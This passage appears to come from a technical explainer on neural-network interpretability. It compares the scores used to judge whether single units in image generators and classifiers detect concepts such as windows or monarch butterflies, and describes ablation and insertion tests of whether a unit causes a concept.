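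A threshold that suits a balanced test can be a poor choice in ordinary use. In the bell-curve model, if 10% of kitchens have large windows, the threshold with the highest overall accuracy is about 1.4 standard deviations above the midpoint. The unit then exceeds it in only 26% of the kitchens with large windows and 1.4% of the others. Overall accuracy is about 91%, hardly better than the 90% from always predicting "no large window", but positive predictions become much more reliable, and about two thirds of them are right.

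### What smoothing and skew do to the figures

An overlap measured from published density curves depends on the width of the bumps. Wide bumps spread out both curves and increase the overlap. For bell curves and 800 pictures in each group, a common rule of thumb sets the bump width at about 0.28 standard deviations, which raises an overlap of 0.44 to about 0.45. A width of half a standard deviation raises it to 0.49. Very narrow bumps lower the overlap, because they make random gaps between individual pictures look like gaps between the groups. Bump width does not affect the accuracy at 8.03, which comes from counting pictures.

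A unit matched to a concept often has skewed activations, near its resting level in most pictures and far above it in a few, so the curve has a tall hump on the left and a long tail on the right. Stretching or squeezing the activation scale doesn't change the order of the pictures, so the AUC and the true overlap stay the same. It does change the separation of 1.56 standard deviations, which means little for curves with a long tail. Smoothing also works badly on such data, because one bump width can be too wide for the hump and too narrow for the tail.

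The estimated AUC is most likely to be wrong when the two groups have curves of different shapes. For example, a unit might be far more active in 56.4% of kitchens with large windows than it ever is in kitchens without them, and behave in the other 43.6% exactly as it does in kitchens without them. The best threshold is then just above the unit's highest peak in kitchens without large windows. The balanced accuracy is 78.2%, the same as for the bell curves, but most of the other figures are different.

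| | Two equal bell curves | All-or-nothing unit |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| Overlap | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Misses, as a share of window pictures | 21.8% | 43.6% |
| False alarms, as a share of other pictures | 21.8% | 0% |
| Window pictures in which the unit is less active than in the median picture without a large window | 6% | 22% |

These two cases would support quite different accounts of a unit. With the bell curves, the unit tracks large windows throughout, but with a lot of noise. Many of its misses lie just below the threshold, and lowering the threshold would recover them but also produce more false alarms. The all-or-nothing unit is a perfect sign of some windows and gives no information about the rest. Lowering its threshold doesn't help, because it adds the missed pictures and pictures without large windows at the same rate.

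A plot of the density curves shows a difference between the two cases that the accuracy and the overlap do not. For the all-or-nothing unit, the curve for window pictures has two humps, one of them directly under the curve for the other pictures. The last row of the table gives this difference as a number.

Bau and colleagues' description of unit 314 fits the second case somewhat better. They describe a strong gap between the groups, but they also say that large windows can often appear without activating the unit. With two equal bell curves, only 6% of window pictures would have the unit as inactive as it typically is in kitchens without large windows. But "often" doesn't specify a rate, and two example kitchens are too few to estimate one. The real curves may well lie between these two cases. Bau and colleagues conclude only that other units could potentially draw the windows in those pictures,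 which would take a separate experiment to test.

### Single-neuron classifiers in language models

Wes Gurnee and coauthors later ran a related test on language models using sparse probes, which are small classifiers that may read only k of the model's neurons (described in Feucht and Bau, 2024, *Neuron Interpretation*). With k = 1, the probe must use a single neuron to separate texts that have some property from texts that lack it. This search starts from a property and looks for the neuron that best predicts it, whereas dissection starts from the unit.

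Gurnee and coauthors found neurons in the middle layers that represent a broad property of the text, such as whether it is Python code, and neurons in the early layers that are active for several unrelated short phrases. Such an early-layer neuron would produce many false alarms in a test like the one on unit 314. If it is active for ten equally common, unrelated phrases, nine out of ten of its activations are false alarms for any one of them, even if it never misses that phrase.

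The same work points out that a neuron can score poorly because the category it is tested on is too broad. A small model might have one neuron for text in capital letters, while a larger model might have separate neurons for capitals in acronyms, in Python constants and in shouting on the internet. Someone who tested the acronym neuron as a predictor of capital letters in general would count every shouted sentence as a miss, even if the neuron predicted acronyms very well.

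Unit 314 could have a low score for this reason too. Suppose a unit is active in every kitchen with a window above the sink and in no others, and that half of all large windows are above the sink. Its balanced accuracy is 75% for "large window", slightly below that of unit 314, and 100% for "window above the sink". Since some units in a kitchen generator match only halves of windows, a category narrower than "large window" is a serious possibility. Sorting the missed kitchens by the kind of window they contain would test this. If the misses are concentrated among, say, small-paned windows or windows at the edge of the picture, the unit matches a narrower concept than its label, but if they are spread evenly over all kinds, it is an unreliable predictor.

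## Which scores mislead

Balanced accuracy is one of several scores for single units, and a unit can look nearly perfect on one score and useless on another. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Ella Gale and colleagues measured how far the scores diverge. They recorded 5,210 hidden units in AlexNet on 721,536 photographs that the network had classified correctly. The photographs belong to 1,000 classes, so a typical class makes up only about 0.1% of the total.

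### One butterfly unit, several scores

Localist selectivity is the strictest of their scores. A unit passes if every image of some class activates it more than any image of any other class does, much as a grandmother cell would. None of the 5,210 units passed.

Precision is the share of images above an activation threshold that belong to the class. Gale and colleagues used the 60 images that activated each unit most. They were following Zhou and colleagues, who had called a unit an object detector if more than 75% of its top images showed the same thing.

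Class-conditional mean activity selectivity, or CCMAS, compares averages:

CCMAS = (m₁ − m₀) / (m₁ + m₀),

where m₁ is the unit's mean activation on images of the class and m₀ is its mean on all other images. The score is 0 if the means are equal and 1 if only the class activates the unit.

The remaining scores come from signal detection. The hit rate, or recall, is 1 minus the miss rate. Informedness is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, or equivalently, twice the balanced accuracy minus 1.

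Unit 1199 in AlexNet's first fully connected layer does very well on two of these scores. Monarch butterflies appear in 59 of its top 60 images, a precision of 0.98, and its CCMAS is 0.92. But the collection contains 1,241 monarchs, so the hit rate for the top 60 is only 5%, and 72 monarchs do not activate the unit at all.

Lowering the threshold catches more butterflies. At the best threshold, the unit's informedness (hit rate minus false-alarm rate) is 0.82. The hit rate cannot exceed 94%, because the unit's activation is zero for 72 monarchs, so the false-alarm rate is at most 12%. The other images outnumber the monarchs by 580 to 1, so a 12% false-alarm rate would mean about 86,000 false alarms and fewer than 1,200 hits.

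Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images above this threshold are not monarchs. They call this a false-alarm rate, but that term normally means the share of images without monarchs that exceed the threshold. They report the same figure for unit 3290, another monarch unit, which has the highest informedness of any unit, 0.91. These two numbers are slightly inconsistent, because an informedness of 0.91 limits the false-alarm rate in the normal sense to 9%, and the share of images above the threshold that lack monarchs to about 98%. Either way, nearly all the images above the unit's threshold lack monarchs, even though its balanced accuracy is about 95%.

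CCMAS can mislead because it uses only averages. Unit 31 in the next layer has the highest CCMAS of any hidden unit, 0.94, so its mean activation on its best class is about 32 times its mean on everything else. Yet only 11 of its 100 top images belong to that class. Most of the 720,000 other images barely activate such a unit, so their mean stays low, but a tiny fraction of them is enough to fill most of the top 100. CCMAS can also be low for a unit that separates a class perfectly. Gale and colleagues constructed an example in which a unit is strongly active on every image but always slightly more active on one class, and its CCMAS is only 0.06.

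They found much the same in two newer classifiers, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They took units that dissection had matched to buses and tested them on 100,000 photographs, including 300 of buses. In VGG-16, unit 191 had an IoU of 0.15, as high as any bus unit's in that network. It was active on 99% of the bus photographs and 64% of the others, and 45 of its top 100 images were of buses. The bus unit with the highest IoU in one version of GoogLeNet had no buses in its top 100, although its mean activation was three times higher for buses than for other images.

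### Useful without being a detector

Gale and colleagues conclude that the hidden layers of these classifiers do not contain object detectors. In their view, the term implies a unit that picks out most images of an object and not much else, and no unit came close. With the threshold set high enough to exclude every other class, the best hit rate of any unit was 8%. They accept that how selective a unit must be to count as a detector is a matter of terminology, and that unit 1199 responds to some unknown feature more common in monarchs than in other classes.

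A unit can still be useful to a classifier without being a clean detector, because the classifier combines many units. For example, a unit with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 8% would have the same informedness as unit 1199. When that unit is above its threshold, the odds of a monarch are about 11 times higher, which raises the probability from 0.17% to 1.9%. If three such units made their errors independently, an image above all three thresholds would be a monarch 71% of the time. Real units probably share some of their errors, so the gain would be smaller, but the network has thousands of units to combine.

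I would not call this a defence of the single-neuron explanation, though.

 The 71% comes from the combination, and each unit alone is still wrong about 98% of the time.

Gale and colleagues suggest that more selective units might be found in generative adversarial networks. The window test allows a rough comparison. The generator's unit 314 has a balanced accuracy of 78.2%, which is an informedness of 0.56. Both monarch units score higher, as does the airplane unit, at 0.71. The monarch units stood out among thousands, and identifying kitchens may be harder than telling butterflies from trucks. Still, I see no evidence in this comparison that unit 314 is a cleaner detector than the units Gale and colleagues rejected.

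### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

A score can also mislead by being high for the wrong label. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary unit is active only on the dogs and the cat, so the right label is "pet".

| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
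| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Precision cannot separate "pet" from "animal", because every active image shows an animal. Recall cannot separate "pet" from "dog", because every dog activates the unit. IoU, counted here over whole images instead of pixels, is highest for the right label. (Oikarinen and colleagues use the words "precision" and "recall" the other way round, because they treat the unit's activity as the truth and the label as a prediction of it. Here the unit is always the predictor.)

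Oikarinen and colleagues turn the example into two general tests. The missing-labels test randomly deletes half of a correct label's positive marks, to imitate a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test doubles the number of positive marks by adding random ones, to imitate a label that is too broad. A good score should fall in both tests. A fall counts if it exceeds 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a score passes if it falls for more than 90% of units in both tests. The team ran the tests on real units from vision and language models, and on simulated units that match their concept perfectly.

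Several of the 18 scores they tested are new here:

- F1 combines precision and recall into 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so it always ranks labels in the same order as IoU.
- Correlation is the ordinary Pearson correlation between a unit's activation and the presence of the concept. Cosine similarity is the same calculation without first subtracting the averages.
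- AUPRC is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold moves.
- Mean activation difference is the unit's average activation on images with the concept minus its average on images without it.

The table gives the share of real units for which each score fell.

| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7% | 0.0% | fails |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% | fails |
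| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fails |
| Balanced accuracy | 64.2% | 99.5% | fails |
| AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | fails |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | fails |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | passes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | passes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | passes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | passes |

For some of these scores, the result depends on whether the concept or the unit's activity is treated as the truth. The balanced accuracy in the table is the one from the window test, with the concept as the truth and the unit as the predictor. Oikarinen and colleagues call it "inverse balanced accuracy". With the roles swapped, balanced accuracy and AUC fail the extra-labels test instead. The AUPRC in the table treats the unit's activity as the truth. The version with the unit as the predictor passed on real units but failed on simulated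 ones when half of all images showed the concept, because doubling the marks then labels every image with the concept and precision is always 1.

The window test is good at detecting labels that are too broad but much worse at detecting labels that are too narrow. It would show that "large window" is too broad for a unit that is active only for windows above the sink. But if unit 314 were active for all bright openings in a wall, including glazed doors, "large window" might score almost as well as the correct description.

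### Why rare concepts cause most of the failures

If we add 994 pictures of furniture, none of which activates the pet unit, to the six animal pictures, the cat is still the only mistake for the label "dog". But it is now one of 998 images without a dog instead of one of four, so the balanced accuracy rises from 87.5% to 99.95%, almost the same as for "pet". The IoU stays at 0.67 because it ignores images that neither activate the unit nor show the concept.

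For a unit that matches its concept perfectly, the algebra is simple. If a share g of all images shows the concept, deleting half of the marks lowers balanced accuracy by

g / (2 × (2 − g)).

That is 2.6 percentage points when the concept appears in 10% of images, 0.25 at 1% and 0.025 at 0.1%. Ordinary accuracy has a similar problem with both kinds of wrong label, because most of the images it counts have nothing to do with the unit or the concept.

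The size of this problem in the window test depends on how often the generator draws what unit 314 really tracks, which nobody has reported. Sampling equal groups of 800 pictures does not help, because balanced accuracy depends only on the rates within each group, and glazed doors would be as rare among 800 pictures without large windows as among all such pictures.

Making the groups equal in size does change most of the scores that pass. In the next table, the assumed hit rate is 78.2%, the assumed false-alarm rate is 21.8%, and only how common the concept is varies. For each picture, IoU and correlation here compare whether the unit is above its threshold with whether the concept is there.

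| Share of pictures with the concept | 50% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Precision | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| F1 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| IoU | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.13 |

The same unit can therefore have an F1 of 0.78 on a balanced sample and 0.07 on ordinary output. Anyone who reports F1 from a balanced sample should also report how common the concept is in ordinary output, or readers will think the unit predicts the concept far better than it does.

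Passing both tests is only a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passes, but its ability to rank correct labels above incorrect ones dropped from 0.90 to 0.04 (1 is perfect) when Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation in one network. The next layer can cancel this constant, so it has no functional importance. Adding a constant doesn't affect correlation, but correlation fails the extra-labels test if half of the images are chosen because they activate the unit most strongly, a sampling method that some studies of language models use.

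A score that fails a test can still be useful. On units with known concepts, mostly in output layers, correlation ranked labels best, with an average of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for F1, IoU and the window test's balanced accuracy, and 0.76 for AUC. Balanced accuracy was about as good as IoU at picking the right label from a list, but it is weak at choosing between a label and a narrower version of it.

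### Scoring with labelled photographs and with prompts

AUC is popular partly because, unlike IoU, it does not need marked pixels. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) uses it to label units in classifiers. The paper's method, INVERT, searches for the label with the highest AUC, and a label can combine categories with AND, OR and NOT.

INVERT works well when the candidate labels are equally broad. Each output unit of an ImageNet classifier has a known class, and INVERT found the right one for 73% to 87% of them, depending on the network. Dissection was right for about 19%, though it was limited to rough masks made from boxes drawn around the objects.

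When candidate labels differ in breadth, the narrow ones tend to score higher. For unit 88 of the classifier ResNet18, INVERT's best label was "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", which covers 0.3% of the images and had an AUC of 0.96. When Bykov and colleagues required a label to cover at least 1%, the best one was a broad mixture of public transport and motor vehicles, excluding cars, and the AUC fell to 0.82. They acknowledge that INVERT produces precise but narrow labels unless the user sets a minimum coverage.

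INVERT also reports whether an AUC is statistically significant, but this is a weak safeguard. For a class of 50 images among 50,000, an AUC of 0.58 is significant at the usual 5% level. The best of 1,000 labels unrelated to the unit would reach about 0.63 by chance.

A wrong label can also have a high AUC. INVERT labelled one ResNet18 unit "African chameleon". When Bykov and colleagues added photographs with Chinese watermarks to the collection, the label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99.

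Text-to-image models make it possible to test labels that are not on a fixed list of concepts. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) turns a proposed label into a prompt, generates pictures from it, and feeds them to the classifier that contains the unit. It then compares the unit's activations on these pictures with those on a control set of ordinary photographs, using AUC and the mean activation difference. For output units, correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random labels had 0.44 to 0.49. *LINE* (2026), a newer method that labels units with the help of a language model, still uses both scores.

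The approach can't be applied directly to unit 314, because it requires feeding pictures into the network and the kitchen generator accepts only random numbers. Its scores also depend on what the text-to-image model can draw. The labelling method MILAN averaged an AUC of 0.65 or less on every network tested, but some of its low scores may reflect the pictures and not the labels, because it often gives labels that are hard to draw, such as "white areas".

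Labeling pictures by their prompts also leaves some labels missing. Only the generated pictures count as positives, so if the prompt is "window", every control photograph of a room with a window counts as a picture without one. These errors barely change the AUC or the mean activation difference, which makes both scores convenient here, but the same insensitivity hides unit labels that are too narrow. Suppose a unit is active on all dogs, its label is "Dalmatian", and 2% of the control photographs show dogs. The generated Dalmatians would activate the unit more than nearly all the control photographs, so the AUC would be about 0.99.

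Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring recall and precision on different images. Generated pictures of a concept can be used to measure recall, which is how often the concept activates the unit. People or a labelling model can then measure precision by checking how many of the ordinary images that activate the unit show the concept. The F1 score combines recall and precision.

### Units that signal a concept by its absence

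All of these methods identify units that become more active when a concept is present. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) study units that become less active. In one experiment, they trained a small network to classify whether an image contained a green pixel. Red and blue pixels sent a positive signal to the output for "no green pixel" and green pixels sent a negative one, so a green pixel switched it off.

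They looked for the same effect in ordinary image classifiers. For each unit in a late layer, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. In VGG19, average activation fell from 2.98 to 2.68 with a random patch and to 0.94 with a patch of the kind that activated the unit least. The second kind of patch also caused a large drop in ResNet-50, from 0.18 to 0.03, and a smaller one in a vision transformer. Some units seemed to help separate similar classes. For example, one that responded to border collies was suppressed by features of Leonbergers, another dog breed.

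A rule that predicts a concept when a unit is above its threshold overlooks units that become less active when the concept is present. If large windows lowered a unit's activation, the rule might have a balanced accuracy of 25%, while the reverse rule, "below the threshold means a window", would have 75%. Dissection would miss the unit too, because it compares concepts only with the places where a unit is most active. Precision, F1 and IoU would all be close to zero, as they are when a unit is unrelated to a rare concept. An AUC well below 0.5 or a negative correlation would reveal the relationship.

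A NOT in a unit's label only describes where the unit tends to be inactive, and is not evidence that the excluded concept suppresses it. Hesse and colleagues tested such labels from an earlier IoU-based method and found that pasting in the excluded concept lowered activation hardly more than pasting in a random patch.

Hesse and colleagues did not test image generators. The kitchen generator is a reasonable one to test because it shrinks negative activations instead of setting them to zero, so a strongly suppressed unit still differs from an inactive one.

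### Choosing a score

| Question | Suitable score | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| When the unit is active, how often is the concept there? | Precision, on an ordinary mix of pictures | Cannot expose a label that is too broad |
| How many pictures of the concept does the unit catch? | Recall | Cannot expose a label that is too narrow |
| How well does the unit separate pictures with and without the concept? | Balanced accuracy or AUC | Hides false alarms and narrow labels when the concept is rare |
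| Which of several labels fits best? | Correlation, F1 or IoU | Values depend on how common the concept is in the sample |
| Does the unit become less active when the concept is present? | AUC below 0.5, or negative correlation | Does not show that the concept suppresses the unit |

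## Testing whether one unit causes the concept

Every score so far compares a unit's activations with finished pictures, so even a perfect score would not show that the unit helps to draw the concept. Like the invented tree unit A, unit 314 could predict windows only because something else causes both its activations and the windows, while its own output has no effect on later layers. Layer 6 of the kitchen generator applies 4,608 weights to each map from layer 5, nine for each of layer 6's 512 units. If the weights on unit 314's map were all close to zero, the unit would have almost no effect on the picture. Large weights would not prove that it has an effect, because a later layer can cancel what an earlier one adds.

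An experimenter can test whether a unit causes a concept to appear by changing the unit and redrawing the picture from the same random numbers. For example, they can compare a picture of a kitchen with the one the generator draws when that unit is off. Drug trials have to compare groups of patients because the same patient can't both take the drug and not take it.

### Forcing a unit off and on

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues use ablation, which forces units to zero, and insertion, which forces them to a high value, k. The test for one unit and one concept has six steps.

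1. Feed the generator random numbers, stop at the chosen layer and store every activation.
2. Choose which positions in the unit's feature map to change.
3. Set the unit to zero at those positions, leave all other activations alone, and run the remaining layers.
4. Return to the stored activations, set the unit to k at those positions, and run the remaining layers again.
5. Run the segmentation network on both pictures to mark the concept.
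6. Repeat with new random numbers and average the results.

As before, f is the part of the network after the chosen layer. If r_rest stands for all the activations that the experimenter leaves alone, the ablated picture x_a and the inserted picture x_i are

x_a = f(0, r_rest) and x_i = f(k, r_rest).

Write s_c(x) for the amount of concept c that the segmentation network marks in picture x, and E for the average over random numbers and positions. Then

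average causal effect = E[s_c(x_i)] − E[s_c(x_a)].

Bau and colleagues divide the amounts by how much of the concept the generator normally draws, so that rare and common concepts are comparable.

Suppose doors normally cover 2% of the area. Inserting unit A raises this to 5%, and ablating it lowers it to 1%, so the effect is 4 percentage points, or 2 after the division. Inserting unit B raises the area to 6%, and ablating it leaves it at 2%. The effect is the same, but only unit A is necessary for any of the doors the generator normally draws. It is therefore worth reporting the insertion and ablation results separately.

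The choice of k also matters. In 2018, Bau and colleagues used the unit's average activation where the concept is present, with more weight on positions that the concept covers more fully:

k = Σ a(p) m(p) / Σ m(p),

where a(p) is the activation at position p and m(p) is the share of that position's patch that the concept covers. If a unit has activations of 6, 4 and 1 at three positions, and doors cover all, half and none of them, k is (6 + 2) / 1.5, or about 5.3. In the 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues instead forced each unit to the level that it exceeds at 1% of positions. That level is high for every unit, whereas k is high only for units that are more active where doors appear.

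The choice of positions matters because a rare object is unlikely to appear in most parts of a picture. When searching for units that cause doors, Bau and colleagues (2018) took half of their positions from places with a door and half from places without one that would gain a door if every unit in the layer were set to k. For the final measurement, they ablated units across the whole picture and inserted them at single positions chosen at random.

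### Doors on walls but not in the sky

The effect of an insertion can depend almost entirely on its position. Bau and colleagues showed this with a generator of church pictures by forcing 20 door units in layer 4 together, rather than a single unit. Each position in the layer's 8×8 maps corresponds to a patch of 32×32 pixels.

The 2018 experiment set the 20 units to k at one position. The same change produced a different door on each of five buildings, suited to the building in size, orientation, material and style. Where there was already a door, the change could make it larger.

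In a 2020 experiment, researchers took the 20 units with the highest IoU (intersection over union) with doors and tried to insert a door by activating them at every position in 10,000 pictures, for a total of 640,000 attempts. Doors appeared easily on buildings, especially on top of an existing window, but almost never on trees or in the sky.

Bau and colleagues (2018) traced what happened to the failed doors by measuring how much each unit in the later layers changed relative to its usual activation. The changes grew from layer to layer and peaked at layer 12. By layer 14, the last before the colours, they were stronger near buildings than near trees or sky. Bau and colleagues conclude that later layers can suppress an object that does not suit its surroundings, but they do not explain how. The forced values are the same everywhere, so the information that determines whether a door appears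 must be in the rest of layer 4, which consists of the other 492 units at that position and all the units at other positions.

Whether these units cause doors therefore depends on the background. If insertion adds 10 percentage points of door on walls and nothing elsewhere, and walls take up 30% of positions, the average effect is 3 points, which is too low for walls and too high for everywhere else. Bau and colleagues therefore also report the effect separately for each kind of background. The failures in the sky may matter little for ordinary pictures, though, because the generator may rarely activate its door units there on its own.

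### The missing test of unit 314

The generator experiments in the main 2020 paper change groups of units, and the paper does not report what happens to windows when unit 314 is forced off or on. Bau and colleagues explained in 2018 that the causal measure also works for a single unit, but that objects tended to depend on more than one.

A simple test would be to ablate unit 314 in the 800 kitchens with large windows, to see how many of the windows disappear without it, and to insert it in the other 800, to see whether it can produce a window by itself. Ablation should do little in kitchens where the unit is already near zero. If the unit were near zero in 40% of the kitchens with large windows, ablation could remove the windows in at most about 60% of those kitchens. Until someone reports such a test, the 78.2% accuracy is evidence only that the unit predicts large windows.

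### StyleSpace

The best evidence that a single channel can control a concept comes from StyleGAN2, a later generator from NVIDIA. The generator first turns its random numbers into a second list of 512 numbers, called w. Each layer then uses w to compute one number per channel, which sets how strongly the layer uses that channel's feature map. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) call each of these numbers a style channel in *StyleSpace Analysis*.

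A new feature map k is then roughly

Σ sᵢ (W_ki ⋆ Fᵢ),

where Fᵢ is the feature map of channel i, sᵢ is its style, W_ki holds the trained weights, and ⋆ means applying those weights at every position. The network also rescales the result.

A style is a single value that scales a whole feature map, unlike an activation, which belongs to one position in the picture. Setting a style to zero is close to ablation, because it removes the map from the calculation. Raising it is less like insertion, because it strengthens the map's existing pattern and cannot add activation at a chosen position. For example, if a map is active around the ears of every face, its style could determine whether the ears have earrings.

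To find channels with a local effect, Wu and colleagues calculated how much each part of a picture would change if one style changed slightly. They kept the most affected area, made it the same size as a region such as the hair, and scored the match as

shared area / (area of the region)².

Squaring the area gives small regions more weight. They repeated this for 1,000 pictures, and counted a channel as local if the same region scored highest in most of them and at least twice as often as any other region.

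| Generator | Channels acting on feature maps | Local channels | Regions most often affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 6,048 | 1,871 (31%) | clothes 35%, hair 21% |
| Bedrooms | 5,376 | 421 (8%) | bed 28% |
| Cars | 5,952 | 913 (15%) | windows 33%, wheels 27% |

The face generator has another 3,040 styles for converting feature maps into colours, and none of them had a local effect.

A local channel may not control a whole concept. In the car generator, about 300 channels act mainly on windows, so none can be called *the* window channel on this evidence. A local effect may also have no obvious meaning. Wu and colleagues examined the ten most local channels for each of nine face regions and judged that 62 of the 90 controlled something meaningful, though they describe this judgement as subjective.

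They also looked for channels that control 26 attributes, such as grey hair. For each attribute, they took 1,000 generated faces that a classifier rated as strong examples and ranked the channels by how far and how consistently their styles differed from normal. This ranking only identifies channels that predict the attribute, so they then changed each of the top 30 and looked at the resulting faces.

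For 16 of the 26 attributes, at least one channel changed the attribute without noticeably changing others. The top-ranked channel, which was the best predictor of the attribute, did this for 14 of the 26 (about 54%). For the other 12, the top-ranked channel may still have affected the attribute while changing other things too. These counts are the most direct evidence here on how often the best predictor of an attribute also controls it, although they concern styles and not activations.

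Grey hair and gender each had one controlling channel, but bangs had eight, each for a different hairstyle. Three of those eight also controlled a receding hairline. For ten attributes, none of the top 30 channels controlled the attribute cleanly. One was "young", which involves wrinkles, glasses and grey hair together. The search for local channels did find a control for two others, arched eyebrows and bushy eyebrows, so these failures are partly due to the search method.

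### Searching by intervention

It is also possible to skip the search for predictors and test every channel directly. Karakas, Dirik and colleagues (2022), in *FairStyle*, did this to make StyleGAN2's faces more balanced, for example by making glasses as common as no glasses. They generated 128 random sets of styles. For each channel j, they made two versions of every face, one with the style lowered by 10 and one with it raised by 10, and ran a classifier C for the attribute on both. The channel's score is the average difference:

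score(j) = (1 / 128) × Σ |C(face with sⱼ − 10) − C(face with sⱼ + 10)|.

The search selects the channel with the highest score. It excludes the colour styles and the last four blocks of layers, which control very fine detail. About 4,600 channels remain, so the full search for one attribute takes roughly 1.2 million pictures.

Karakas and colleagues then added a constant to the winning channel in every picture, adjusting the constant until the classifier found the attribute in half of them. About 20% of faces had glasses before the change, and almost exactly half did afterwards. Adding a constant to one channel can therefore change how often a concept appears across a generator's whole output.

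The search has some weaknesses as a test of causation. It always ranks some channel first, even if no channel controls the attribute well. The score ignores the direction of each change, so a channel that adds glasses to half the faces and removes them from the other half could rank as high as one that always adds them. A change of 10 may also be ordinary for one channel and far outside the normal range for another. Testing the top channel on new faces and recording the direction of the change would address the first two problems.

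### Is one channel enough?

A single channel may cause part of a concept but be too weak to produce all of it. *Attribute-specific Control Units in StyleGAN for Fine-grained Image Manipulation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a channel that adds only part of a goatee. A style can only strengthen its feature map where the map is already active, and this map covers only part of the area where a goatee should be.

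Their solution is to change a small group of styles, which they call a control unit, and to alter the feature maps those styles act on so that the maps cover the target region more fully. They compared control units with single StyleSpace channels on 3,000 faces that lacked the attribute. An edit succeeded if it raised the classifier's score by one standard deviation before the face stopped looking realistic. Region purity is the share of the squared pixel change that falls inside the target region.

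| | Bangs | Bushy eyebrows | Black hair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, single channel | 78% | 84% | 58% |
| Success, control unit | 97% | 93% | 84% |
| Region purity, single channel | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Region purity, control unit | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.86 |

The control units did better on every measure in the table, but the single channels still worked on most faces. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of using several channels, because Wang and colleagues also changed the feature maps. For bangs, the single channel was only one of several that StyleSpace had found, each producing a different hairstyle.

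Yan, Zhao and Shen (2023), in *Attribute-Specific Manipulation Based on Layer-Wise Channels*, conclude that whether one channel is enough to control an attribute depends on the attribute. They found that lipstick is controlled by the same channel that Wu and colleagues had identified, and they consider that channel sufficient. For more complex attributes, Yan and colleagues found several channels that each control a part.

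They compared edits by dividing the change in the target attribute by the average change in other attributes. Editing several channels instead of one doubled the change in glasses but raised this ratio only from 7.3 to 7.4. For gender, the ratio fell from 4.5 to 4.4. In these cases, using more channels made the edit stronger but not much more specific to the target attribute.

Yan and colleagues also dispute StyleSpace's control for glasses. They report a ratio of only 0.5 for it, meaning other attributes changed more than glasses did. Their results for smiling weaken this evidence. Both methods rank the same channel first for smiling, yet Yan and colleagues report a ratio of 2.5 for StyleSpace and 8.4 for their own method. Something other than the choice of channel, such as the strength of the edit, may explain part of the gap. Two of the three channels they list for glasses are also on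 StyleSpace's list.

### What can go wrong, and how to check

Zero may be an unnatural value for a unit. Units in Progressive GAN can have negative activations, so zero is not their lowest value and may not be their usual one. If a unit is usually near 2 in kitchens without windows, forcing it to zero gives the later layers an input that may have been rare in training. The generator also rescales activations relative to each other, so changing one unit can affect others.

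One check is to replace the unit's map with its average in pictures without the concept, or with its map from another picture. If windows disappear when the unit is set to zero but remain after this replacement, the zero value itself probably made them disappear. For style channels, Yan and colleagues limit each change to three standard deviations, which keeps the channel close to its normal range.

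Researchers can use image-quality scores to check whether an intervention damages pictures in general. Bau and colleagues (2018) picked 20 units that they had linked to visible flaws, and ablated them in pictures that strongly activated those units. The FID fell from 43.16 to 27.14, and a lower FID means the pictures are statistically closer to real photographs. Ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17. People preferred the altered picture to the original 72.4% of the time when the ablation targeted the flaw-linked units, and 49.9% of the time when it targeted random ones.

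The comparison with random units rules out the possibility that switching off any 20 units would have improved the pictures. But the random units may have been barely active in those pictures, which Bau and colleagues had chosen because the flawed units were highly active in them. A stricter control would switch off units that are as active as the flawed ones in the same places but match a different concept.

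FID compares whole collections of pictures, so it can miss a few badly damaged ones. It can also rise for harmless reasons. In *FairStyle*, FID rose from 14.11 to 14.72 after the changes. Karakas and colleagues expected a small rise because a balanced set of faces differs from the unbalanced photographs used in training.

The labelling model may also make mistakes on altered pictures. Wu and colleagues found that a lipstick classifier could miss lipstick on a man's face, probably because the two rarely appeared together in its training photographs. An edit that made a face look more masculine could then seem to remove lipstick. They therefore measured the change in the classifier's raw score instead of its yes-or-no answer. As a control, they kept the styles the same and changed only the random fine detail in hair, skin and background, so that any change in the score would show how noisy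 the classifier was. For doors and windows, a second segmentation network could label the altered pictures, or people could check a sample of them.

Finally, an intervention may change more than its target. Wu and colleagues measure this with attribute dependency. They change the target attribute by a fixed amount, then average the changes in the classifiers' scores for all other attributes, measured in standard deviations. For gender, grey hair and lipstick, changing a single style channel affected other attributes less than did two earlier methods that adjust many channels at once.

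Region purity can reveal side effects that no classifier was trained to detect. The single channel for bushy eyebrows had a purity of 0.31, so 69% of the squared pixel change was outside the eyebrows. In scenes, if ablation turned a window into a painting, it would seem completely successful from a count of window pixels alone. Bau and colleagues observed this kind of substitution when they ablated window units. Measuring the area of every concept before and after the intervention would reveal the substitution.

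## Testing whether several units produce the concept

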